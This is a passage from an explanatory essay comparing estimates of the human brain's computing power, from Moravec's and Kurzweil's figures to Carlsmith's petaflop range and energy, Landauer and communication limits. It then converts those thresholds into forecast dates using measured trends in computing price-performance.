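| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 200 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, for function | 10^16 | 100 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, for copying a person | 10^19 | 100,000 |
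| Kurzweil, 2024, as the review reports it | 10^14 | 1 |

One of Moravec's checks implies the 1 in the top row, although he didn't choose that figure himself. He had scaled up from the retina by volume and never multiplied synapses by anything. For the check, he used his observation that well-balanced computers tend to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so they can run through their whole memory in about a second. At one byte per synapse, the brain has 100 million megabytes, which matches his threshold of 100 million MIPS. One byte per synapse and one instruction per second for each byte make one instruction per synapse per second.

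Kurzweil's 200 is how often a synapse could be active, and the useful number is how often it is active on average. The range that Carlsmith's review for Open Philanthropy settled on, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, is 200 to 2,000 times lower. Putting it into the 1999 formula gives

10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^14

with one calculation per arriving spike, as Kurzweil assumed. The top of this range is Moravec's figure. Kurzweil's other uncertain input was probably too low, as many estimates give the brain up to 10^15 synapses, and with that many the range becomes 10^14 to 10^15. He was right that his estimate was high, but the cautious-looking total combined a firing rate that was far too high with a synapse count that may have been too low.

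Moravec's estimate and the corrected version of Kurzweil's are close, but they don't confirm each other because they measure the computation needed for different tasks. Moravec's 10^14 is for efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand neurons do together and ignore individual spikes. The corrected Kurzweil figure counts every spike but includes almost no computation for processing them. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which rates the brain by how many signals cross its synapses each second, treats that count as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate neurons and their connections, and leaves out communication inside neurons.

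The lower firing rate also weakens Moravec's doubt that 1,000 instructions per second are enough to simulate a neuron, since he, like Kurzweil, was thinking of the peak rate. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, whose neighbours fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, receives only 100 to 1,000 spikes a second, which leaves one to ten instructions per spike. That's still very tight for an ordinary computer, which has to fetch the synapse's weight before adding it, but it's much closer to enough than Moravec thought.

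The correction also greatly lowers the estimate for copying a person. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and a thousand calculations each time a spike reaches a synapse, the estimate falls from 10^19 to between 10^16 and 10^17 calculations per second. This holds only if the program can avoid doing calculations for a synapse between spikes.

The rest of the hundredfold gap comes from a margin Kurzweil added deliberately. His functional estimates in 2005 began at Moravec's 10^14, and the margin raised them to 10^16. Simulating neurons in detail raises the figure another thousandfold, to 10^19. Neither increase is based on a different measurement of the brain.

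### Hall's human equivalents

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on nanotechnology, treats the two figures as rival standards in his book *Beyond AI* (2007), and he revisited the passage in a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute. He rates machines by the exponent of their speed, so one that performs 10^11 operations per second scores 11. He calls his standards "human equivalent processing power", or HEPP.

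The Kurzweil HEPP is 16. Hall adds 11 for the neurons, 4 for up to 10,000 connections each and 2 for up to 100 firings a second, for a total of 17. He then subtracts 1 because these numbers are maximums and the brain isn't always working at full capacity. The Moravec HEPP is 13.5, the average of the 13 and 14 in Moravec's two books. The Minsky HEPP is 11, about the speed of the best desktop computers in 2007, because the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky kept insisting that existing computers were already fast enough.

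Hall explains the gap by saying that Kurzweil expects engineers to copy the circuits of real brains at a fairly low level, while Moravec expects them to find less computationally demanding ways to do many things that the brain "does the hard way". This explains the difference between the two kinds of threshold well, but it doesn't quite fit Kurzweil's 2005 book, which gives 10^16 for imitating the functions of brain regions and 10^19 only for simulating neurons. It fits his 1999 figure better.

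Hall's discount for a brain that isn't fully active was also too small. Replacing 100 firings a second with 0.1 to 1 lowers the rating by 2 or 3 points instead of 1, which puts a neuron-by-neuron count at 14 to 15. On Hall's scale, the firing rate therefore accounts for 1 to 2 of the 2.5 points between Kurzweil and Moravec. His averaging of Moravec's 13 and 14 is also questionable, because the 14 was a correction of the 13.

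Hall's best guess was the Moravec standard, and he had expected a $1,000 machine to reach it around 2020. By 2009 he thought a hobbyist could already reach it, because graphics processors costing roughly $500 offered a couple of teraflops each. The Moravec standard, a rating of 13.5, would take about fifteen of them, or some $8,000, not counting the rest of the computer. The Kurzweil standard would have taken about 5,000 processors and $2.5 million.

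### When each threshold is the right one

One argument for a high threshold is that someone who doesn't know which details of the brain matter can still copy all of them, but this takes more computing power. Bostrom sharpened this argument in his 1998 paper. He thought it plausible that engineers could eventually replace each group of a thousand neurons with something that needs much less computation, and so get down to Moravec's 1,000 instructions per neuron. But if they have to build a working brain neuron by neuron before they can find those replacements, the first human-level AI would need the high figure, even if every later one could run on the low one.

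Programs that don't copy the brain may face a similar problem. Hall complained that slow computers had pushed AI researchers towards fast methods, and that researchers had wasted a great deal of effort speeding up programs that weren't intelligent yet. He thought they should find an algorithm that works and then make it efficient. This approach requires a much faster computer than the finished program will need, so a date based on the finished program's threshold would be too early for the first success.

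The case for a low threshold is that engineers rarely have to reproduce a biological part to replace it. Kurzweil's example is an artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and releases insulin without simulating the cells that normally do this. He also argued that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has nothing to do with processing information, and that models of whole regions are often simpler than models of the neurons in them. If this is right, the 10^19 estimate includes a lot of biological detail that a thinking machine doesn't need.

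This argument has limits. Moravec pointed out that a general-purpose computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task, and the brain is full of specialised circuits. His threshold already includes that extra computing for vision, because he based it on programs running on ordinary computers. For abilities such as planning a day or following a conversation, nobody in the 1990s had a program good enough to show how much extra computing would be needed.

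AI's development since then favours the lower kind of threshold. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the software of intelligence to come mainly from studying the brain region by region. In his 2024 book he credits the recent surge in AI to many-layered neural networks, which learn from examples and only loosely resemble real neurons. Building them didn't require copying the cortex's circuits, so Bostrom's reason for requiring the high figure didn't apply. Hall's reason still applies, because researchers need spare computing power for experiments. Kurzweil's hundredfold margin is one guess at how much they need.

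## The petaflop figure: counting spikes, and limits from energy and communication

Most petaflop estimates repeat Kurzweil's 1999 multiplication with a lower firing rate. In 2017, for example, the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and one firing per second to get 10^15 FLOP/s, and warned of "many poorly understood complications". In his review, Carlsmith goes through the complications one at a time and ends with a range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

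He calls this approach the mechanistic method. It assumes that what happens inside a neuron matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A program that reproduced those signals correctly could then ignore most of the cell's chemistry. It would still need computing power for the spikes themselves, for learning, and for the brain's slower or rarer signals.

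### One to a hundred operations per spike

The largest item is the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that arrive at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight, which a program can compute with one addition. An artificial neural network also has to multiply each weight by its input, because its inputs can take many values, while a spike either arrives or doesn't.

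The addition doesn't have to be precise. Estimates of how many different strengths or voltages a neuron can tell apart run from two to about a hundred, and 8 bits can represent 256. Carlsmith therefore guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP. At one such operation per spike, matching the brain's synapses would take 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

The channels that a spike opens at a synapse take some milliseconds to close, so the effect of one spike can overlap with the next, and the overlap may decide whether the neuron fires. Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations per spike for this, and about 10 more for learning. With 240 trillion synapses and five spikes a second, he gets at least 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Synapses are also unreliable. At some of them, a spike has less than a one-in-ten chance of releasing any transmitter. A program can imitate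 that by drawing a random number, which takes little computation.

Carlsmith's lower figure of 1 operation per spike comes from a model. His upper figure of 100 covers Sarpeshkar's 40, and the rest is a margin for anything else he has missed. This range gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synapses.

### Deciding whether to fire

A simulation must also work out whether each neuron fires, which may take about as much computation as processing the spikes that arrive at synapses. The brain has a thousand to ten thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but each synapse receives a spike once a second or less, while a program may have to check every neuron every millisecond, a thousand to ten thousand times as often.

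How much each check costs depends on the model of the neuron.

| Model of the neuron | Operations per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the simple rule in many artificial networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, which tracks several kinds of ion channel | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |

Izhikevich devised his model to reproduce the firing patterns that neuroscientists have recorded, such as a neuron that fires quickly at first and then slows down. Carlsmith considers it a reasonable default. He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, and his impression is that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists who have a view on this would agree. Tests against real neurons give some support to the simpler models, several of which predict 60 to 100 percent of the predictable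 spikes, depending on the type of cell. But most of these tests used neurons in a dish and injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites.

The computation needed could also be less than the table suggests. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that a program could store a neuron's inputs over many time steps and then calculate all at once when the neuron would have fired.

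### Learning and the slower signals

Nobody knows how the brain learns, so Carlsmith estimates how much computation several candidate rules would need. The oldest, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on its two sides, and takes perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update. Gradient descent, which is used to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network, because it adds a backward pass to the forward one. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones. It might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

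Energy use also suggests that learning adds only a small factor to the computation. Lennie estimates that more than half of the neocortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else the cells do. If computation is even roughly proportional to energy use, learning would less than double the total. That assumption is doubtful, though, because a slow chemical process can use very little energy and still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate.

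Carlsmith also allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning, but nothing extra for the brain's other signals. Neuropeptides, for example, are large molecules that drift between cells and affect whole populations of them. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a glial cell uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

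Carlsmith finds the electrical synapse, a direct channel between two cells, the hardest exception to dismiss. Current can flow through it at any moment, so a program might have to update it every millisecond. If ordinary synapses receive one spike a second, electrical ones would have to be more than a thousand times rarer to need less computation in total. They are rarer, but Carlsmith gives no count and relies instead on specialists' view that their role is minor.

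### Spikes or milliseconds

Counting synaptic operations only when a spike arrives matters more than any of these allowances. Many simulations, like the one whose computing needs Sandberg and Bostrom estimated, update every synapse every millisecond, though in nearly all of these updates no spike has arrived.

| When the program does arithmetic at a synapse | Events per second in the whole brain | FLOP/s at 1 per event | FLOP/s at 100 per event |
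|---|---|---|---|
| When a spike arrives | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^15 to 10^17 |
| Every millisecond | 10^17 to 10^18 | 10^17 to 10^18 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten, the firing rate by about the same, and the computation needed per spike by a factor of a hundred. Counting operations every millisecond instead of at every spike multiplies the estimate by 1,000 to 10,000, which accounts for most of the gap between Carlsmith's range and the spiking neural network estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

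Counting by spikes seems right for a synapse whose weight is fixed, because nothing about it needs computing between spikes. If some quantity in the synapse fades at a known rate, the program can calculate the change when the next spike arrives. A simulator that IBM researchers described in 2009 updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived. Synapses would also need updating at every step if something in them kept changing in a way that no shortcut could predict. Learning mechanisms are the most likely place to find such changes, since some forms of learning depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes.

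In practice, however, the saving that Zanichelli and colleagues report for programs that wait for spikes is about a hundredfold, while the count of events suggests a thousandfold or more. Ordinary chips are also bad at skipping work. The chip maker Cerebras has said that 50 to 98 percent of the multiplications in deep learning are wasted on hardware that can't skip zeros. A computer rated at a petaflop would therefore run much slower than that on a program that had to find the few active synapses.

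### Why the answer comes out at a petaflop

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of Carlsmith's three ranges are about 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes a second and 10 operations per spike, which multiply to about 10^15 operations a second. Nobody has measured this figure in a brain. It depends on three uncertain ranges, one of which includes an extra margin at its upper end.

The separate ranges for synapses, firing decisions and learning all run up to 10^17, but Carlsmith warns against treating this as agreement between three lines of evidence. He calls his choices of "low" and "high" "neither principled nor fully independent". He began with one operation per spike, then noticed that one or two extra orders of magnitude would cover most of the complications he knew about.

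His probabilities are correspondingly rough. He judges that a petaflop is more likely than not to be enough, which still allows an almost even chance that it falls short. He puts the chance that the brain's work takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He trained in philosophy and talked to more than 30 experts, and he suspects that those who agreed to talk may lean towards lower figures.

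A rough estimate from vision gives a similar figure. EfficientNet-B2, the image-recognition network from the retina comparison, runs on about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposes that such a network does 1 percent of the visual cortex's work, and that matching human accuracy would take a hundred times the computation. Scaled up to the whole brain, this gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Varying these guesses gives anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, and he describes the inputs as "very made-up". Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, made similar estimates in 2019 from speech recognition and translation, and got only 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s. He concluded that a petaflop was sufficient.

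### What 20 watts can pay for

The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, which limits how much it can compute. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and early writer on nanotechnology, used this limit to estimate the brain's computing power long before Carlsmith did. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he calculated the energy needed to send a nerve impulse down an axon.

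Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each stretch of membrane behaves like a small capacitor, a device that stores charge, and the passing impulse discharges it. Merkle put its capacitance at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts, so the energy lost at each jump is

½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

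He allowed 10 watts for useful work, which is enough for at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, and that in this time the signal travels about 100 millimetres and passes through at most 100 synapses. That gives at most about one synapse per millimetre, and so at most about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second.

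Merkle also estimated the rate directly, multiplying 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second to get 10^16. He thought the two results were close. But by his own figure for the energy per impulse, 10^16 impulses a second would use 50 watts, twice what he took the whole brain to consume. The energy argument is therefore evidence that ten impulses a second is too high.

The final conversion is the weak part, because the number of synapses a signal passes through in sequence is not the same as the number it reaches as the axon branches. At one synapse per millimetre, a neuron with 10,000 synapses would need ten metres of axon. More synapses per millimetre would raise Merkle's limit, but he chose the kind of axon that uses the least energy, and thin uninsulated axons use more, which would lower it.

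Lennie's later figure for the total energy a spike uses in the cortex avoids this problem. It is 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, or about 2.6 × 10^-10 joules. If the brain spent all of its 20 watts on spikes, it could produce 8 × 10^10 a second, which is less than one per neuron. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, 8 × 10^13 to 8 × 10^14 spikes would arrive at synapses each second. This is within Carlsmith's range but can't confirm it, because he took his firing rate mainly from Lennie's energy calculations. Merkle's argument is cruder but more independent.

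### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a more general limit. Landauer's principle says that a computer which erases a bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

and 20 watts divided by 3 × 10^-21 joules allows about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

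An ordinary FLOP erases bits because it takes in two numbers and puts out one. An 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, so a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's power could do at most 9 × 10^20 of them a second. The most efficient of the standard digital multiplication circuits would erase about 512 bits per operation, which lowers the limit to about 10^19. Real chips are far less efficient. A V100, a data-centre graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, does 10^14 FLOP/s on 300 watts, using roughly a billion times the minimum energy per FLOP.

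This limit would be a strict ceiling on the brain if the brain did FLOPs, but the brain may not do them. In theory, a computer can also do arbitrarily complicated work while erasing almost no information, by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards. Several physicists Carlsmith consulted still thought the limit holds in practice, because the brain's parts use far more energy than the Landauer minimum. A cortical spike dissipates at least ten billion times that minimum and conveys very little information.

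Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that nerve cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermal energy scale, kT, to register each bit. At that rate, a brain running on 20 watts could register 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^16 bits a second. The petaflop is also in the middle of this range. But registering a bit isn't the same as performing a FLOP, and Carlsmith says he has no clear sense of what registering a bit means here, so the coincidence shouldn't be given much weight.

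### How fast the brain moves messages

Arithmetic is only part of what a computer does, and in big machines it's often the easy part. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, therefore rated the brain by how fast it moves information. Its unit is the traversed edge per second, or TEPS, from a benchmark in which a supercomputer has to search a huge random network by following the links between its points. In the brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link:

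1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 spikes a second = 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Carlsmith multiplies the same two quantities, so the result was bound to fall within his range of 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes. The new information is the speed of the computers, with the 2014 record holder, the Sequoia supercomputer, reaching 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015) describes the brain as between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer.

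The few machines that AI Impacts compared could follow about 1.7 billion links in a network ("traversed edges") a second for each teraflop of speed. At that ratio, a computer able to carry the brain's traffic would be rated at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A one-petaflop machine could follow only 1.7 × 10^12 links a second, about a tenth of the low end of the brain's estimated range. It could perform about 600 operations for each link, so its limit would be communication.

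This is the best reason from any of the checks to think that a petaflop computer might not be enough even if the petaflop estimate is right, but it has weaknesses. The benchmark uses random networks with about 32 links per point, while a neuron has thousands, many of them to its neighbours, which are easier to follow. The ratio also applies to supercomputers of about 2014, which had to pass messages between thousands of separate processors. And Carlsmith, who reports the conversion, says he hasn't vetted estimates of this kind.

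### The case for more than 10^17

Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) provided the most striking evidence for a high figure. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire. A seven-layer network did this very well, but small networks failed. When the researchers removed the neuron's NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage already present, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

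The seven-layer network needs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate per neuron, the brain's 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the petaflop figure.

That multiplication treats every neuron as a big cortical one. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few synapses. Counting only the 16 billion or so in the cortex brings the total down to about 3 × 10^20. The network's size is also an upper limit, since its makers expect that a smaller one could predict the neuron as well. The full total of 2 × 10^21 is more than twice what an ideal 8-bit computer could do on the brain's power. Either neurons compute in some way that uses less energy than any possible FLOP, or predicting a neuron this exactly takes far more computation than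 the neuron itself does.

The second seems much more likely, because predicting a system's behaviour is a different task from matching its abilities. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do the tasks a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a fair test, teaching a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. Christiano was very sceptical that the neuron would succeed.

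A neuron's dendrites may process inputs before they reach the cell body. How much computation this adds again depends on whether a program handles every input at each time step or only the spikes. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one simple rule that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each with its own rule, the total rises only to 1,120. But if the program handles only spikes, about one of the 1,000 inputs is active in any millisecond, and recomputing a hundred branches each time could multiply the number of operations by a hundred or more.

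Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated about 10^21 FLOPS in 2015. He argued that Kurzweil's estimate was out of date because experiments had since shown that dendrites produce their own spikes, which makes one neuron resemble a small convolutional network. He expected the true figure to be higher because he had left out the chemistry inside the cell, and he concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

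His starting numbers are inconsistent, though. He gives the brain 10 trillion synapses, but gives the average neuron in the cerebellum 25,000, which would make about 1.6 × 10^15 in the cerebellum alone. He also says that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing, while the cerebrum does almost everything important. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the cerebellum using less than a tenth of the brain's energy. If the second is right, most of his 10^21 isn't needed for intelligence.

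### What simulations have shown

People who build brain simulations also tend to quote high figures. The IBM team of 2009 estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s, but team member Dharmendra Modha was quoted that year as saying that a computer comparable to the brain would need 4 × 10^16. Henry Markram, who led large European simulation projects, has given 10^18 for a very detailed simulation and 4 × 10^29 for one that follows molecules. Izhikevich thought a real-time simulation would take a million 384-gigahertz processors. In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop on brain emulation, participants favoured a level of detail between spiking neurons, at 10^18, and the cell's small molecules, at 10^25.

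These figures estimate the computation needed to copy the brain's activity, but the copy may not do anything. Dettmers makes this point, although it counts against high estimates as much as low ones. A typical simulation starts from random signals and settles into patterns that look like recordings of brain activity, but nobody knows what the patterns mean. He would give more weight to a simulated visual system that could pass a standard image-recognition test. Chris Eliasmith, a Canadian neuroscientist, has built simulations that perform tasks, such as recognising numbers and predicting sequences of them. They use a very simple model of a spiking neuron and time steps of a millisecond, which is some evidence that simple model neurons can be useful.

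Computing speed isn't the main obstacle. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, simulating all 302 neurons would take less than a billion operations a second. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

### Trying the method on a chip

One way to judge a method is to use it where the answer is known. Carlsmith applies the mechanistic method to the V100, as if he had found the chip and had no idea how it worked. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. If he allows one FLOP per transistor per tick, he gets

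2 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The chip performs about 10^14 operations per second. The method overestimates this by a factor of 200,000 because thousands of transistors work together on each operation. Emulation shows the same thing. When programmers simulated the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor, they needed about a million clock ticks of a modern computer for each tick of the old one.

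The test is a slightly unfair check on the spike count, because it counts every transistor at every tick. That is like counting every synapse at every millisecond, a method Carlsmith rejects. If only 1 percent of the transistors changed state at each tick, a figure chosen for illustration, counting the changes would give 2 × 10^17, still 2,000 times too high. The error also depends on how many parts share one operation. A digital circuit needs about 3,000 transistors to multiply two 8-bit numbers, but an analog circuit, which uses the physics of the currents directly, can do it with 4 to 8. If synapses are more like the analog circuit, the spike count may be only slightly too high.

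There is some evidence that the petaflop figure is too high. Recordings from groups of thousands of neurons show that their activity often follows only about ten independent patterns. Single neurons are noisy, so the brain may use many of them to hold one value reliably, while a digital computer can use a single number. Moravec assumed something like this when he allowed a million instructions a second for each thousand neurons. The finding might not hold generally, because animals in these experiments usually do very simple tasks, which may produce simple patterns.

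Evolution also had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells that grow from a small genome and fit inside a skull, so some of the brain's activity may serve to get around problems that computers don't have. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the longer review, Carlsmith says he finds the reasons for an estimate below his range more persuasive than the reasons for one above it.

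## Turning a threshold into a date

Once a forecaster chooses a threshold N, the predicted date is the starting year plus D × log2(N ÷ R), where R is the speed a fixed sum of money buys in the starting year and D is the doubling time. Estimates of N run from 10^13 to 10^17, but the forecaster's choices of price and doubling time can move the date just as far.

### Why $1,000?

Moravec set his price this way because he thought that, with millions of people already available, machines with human abilities would make sense only if they cost less than a human, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of a hundred of his threshold. He expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use such a machine to imitate one person when it could be simulating physics.

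The $1,000 figure is a strict choice. In a model Moravec sketched in his exchange with Hanson, an AI researcher costs $100,000 a year, and a machine that did the same job would be worth buying at far more than $1,000. Multiplying the price by k makes the date D × log2(k) years earlier, where D is the doubling time of price-performance in years. A buyer with $100,000 gets a hundred times the speed, or 6.6 doublings, and so reaches the threshold ten years earlier if price-performance doubles every 18 months.

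In the same model, spending 100 times as much per researcher makes the hardware available only about six years sooner. The model starts with 100-MIPS workstations that cost $100,000 a year each and halves the cost of computing every year, so the workstations reach 100 million MIPS in about year 20. If the funders fire all but ten researchers and give each of the ten a $10 million machine, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in that time, and that few uses would justify $10 million a year, so most people would have to wait several more years.

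A falling budget can also cancel the trend. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) describes how AI researchers moved from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their budgets shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper, so their programs ran at roughly 1 MIPS for three decades.

### Moravec's date

According to Moravec, an individual AI program could use about 500 MIPS in 1998. His threshold of 100 million MIPS is 200,000 times higher, or 17.6 doublings away.

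| Doubling time | Year the threshold is reached |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 |
| 18 months | 2024 |
| 24 months | 2033 |

Moravec wrote that computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and he thought it was doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s. He saw no sign of a slowdown. Yet he forecast that 100 million MIPS would arrive "in home computers before 2030", and his abstract put it in the 2020s. Reaching it in that decade requires a doubling time of 15 to 22 months, so his forecast was more cautious than the 12-month rate he had just reported. He doesn't explain the difference.

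The starting point is also uncertain. The 500 MIPS figure is for researchers' machines, while Moravec's book page puts personal computers costing a few thousand dollars at just over 100 MIPS in 1997. From there, the threshold is 20 doublings away, and the three dates become 2017, 2027 and 2037. Reaching the threshold for $1,000 instead of, say, $3,000 takes another 1.6 doublings.

### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

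The formula assumes that D stays constant. Kurzweil thinks it shrinks, and he derives this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He assumes that the speed a dollar buys is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows in proportion to that speed. This gives ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed multiplied by spending:

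dW/dt = k × e^(ct) × W, which gives W = A × exp((k/c) × e^(ct))

The constants A, k and c depend on the data. This kind of growth is doubly exponential because the percentage gain each year grows exponentially.

The link from spending to growth is doubtful. In Kurzweil's equation, doubling the money spent doubles the percentage gain. But if improvements get harder to find as chips get better, rising spending may only maintain the old rate. Kurzweil's own variations show how much the result depends on this step. In one, knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to W² and becomes infinite on a particular date, which he rejects because matter and energy are finite.

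The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines is

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

where S is calculations per second for $1,000. From it he drew three dates: $1,000 would buy 10^16, his figure for one brain, around 2023; one cent would buy it around 2037; and $1,000 would buy 10^26, his figure for the whole human race, around 2049. On this curve the doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049.

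The book's main text doesn't follow the curve closely. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the curve reaches 10^17 for $1,000 in 2026, but in the main text Kurzweil expects this in the early 2030s. His finding that growth is accelerating is also not independent of Moravec's, because the notes to Kurzweil's chart *Exponential Growth of Computing* list Moravec's table of computers among the sources.

In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that price-performance was doubling "about every sixteen months", and that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as when his 2005 book came out. The two figures agree, because 11,200 is about 13.5 doublings, or one every 16 months over the 18 years to 2023. He put the gain since 1959 at about 1.6 trillion times, which implies a doubling time of 20 months between 1959 and 2005. So growth sped up on his data, but much less than he had predicted.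 The curve in his 2005 book implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, which is twenty times the gain he reported.

*Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical essay, uses Kurzweil's own data to put the 2023 shortfall at a factor of about 100. Slower growth explains a factor of twenty, so the remaining factor of about five probably means that real machines were already below the curve in 2005. If $1,000 bought about 10^14 calculations per second in 2023, 10^16 was still 6.6 doublings away. Even at sixteen months per doubling, machines at that price would not reach it until about 2032.

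Kurzweil reportedly lowered his threshold by the same factor of a hundred in 2024, from 10^16 to 10^14. The two changes cancel, which leaves the 2023 date unchanged. He may have had good reasons for the lower figure, but the match between his old date and the new hardware is not evidence that his growth law worked.

Moravec's threshold was always 10^14, so the same hardware figure puts his date at about 2023, inside the decade he named. The forecast is impressive, but the speeds may not be comparable. He took his MIPS from benchmark suites that test memory as well as arithmetic, and he thought these reflected the speed most programs get. Recent figures are usually peak arithmetic speeds, which are easier to raise.

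### Measured price-performance

The most recent measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. For 24 kinds of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch divided the combined peak speed of each quarter's sales by the money spent on them. Speed per dollar grew by 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

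This measurement has two advantages over most others. It weights each chip by sales, so a cheap chip that few people buy hardly affects it, whereas Kurzweil's chart shows the best price-performance achieved. It also multiplies each operation by the number of bits it uses, so a chip doesn't score higher merely because it handles shorter numbers. But it still uses peak speed and excludes the cost of the server around the chip. It also values Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which overstates those chips' price-performance.

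Three years is a short period, and longer records show slower growth. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021 found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the models used in machine learning. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 processors from 2007 to 2025. Their speed per dollar rose 40.8 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3 percent for 32-bit, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. The paper doesn't adjust prices for inflation, so the real gains were slightly faster.

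The slowest figures come from AI Impacts. It reported that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, a doubling time of 1.2 years, which is close to what Moravec and Kurzweil had assumed. By early 2017, however, it found that the doubling time had lengthened to 3.7 years. Its *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) then used inflation-adjusted graphics card prices from shops and resellers, and found that the price of 32-bit speed was falling tenfold about every 17 years.

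Part of this slowdown came from cryptocurrency miners, who pushed up the price of graphics cards in 2017, although the trend before then was almost as slow. Chip designers had also given more of each chip to 16-bit arithmetic, which became ten times cheaper in about 10 years, or in 5 for the combined multiply-and-add operations that neural networks use most. AI Impacts suspected that some of this gain was 16-bit speed catching up as it got more space, and that the underlying technology was improving more slowly.

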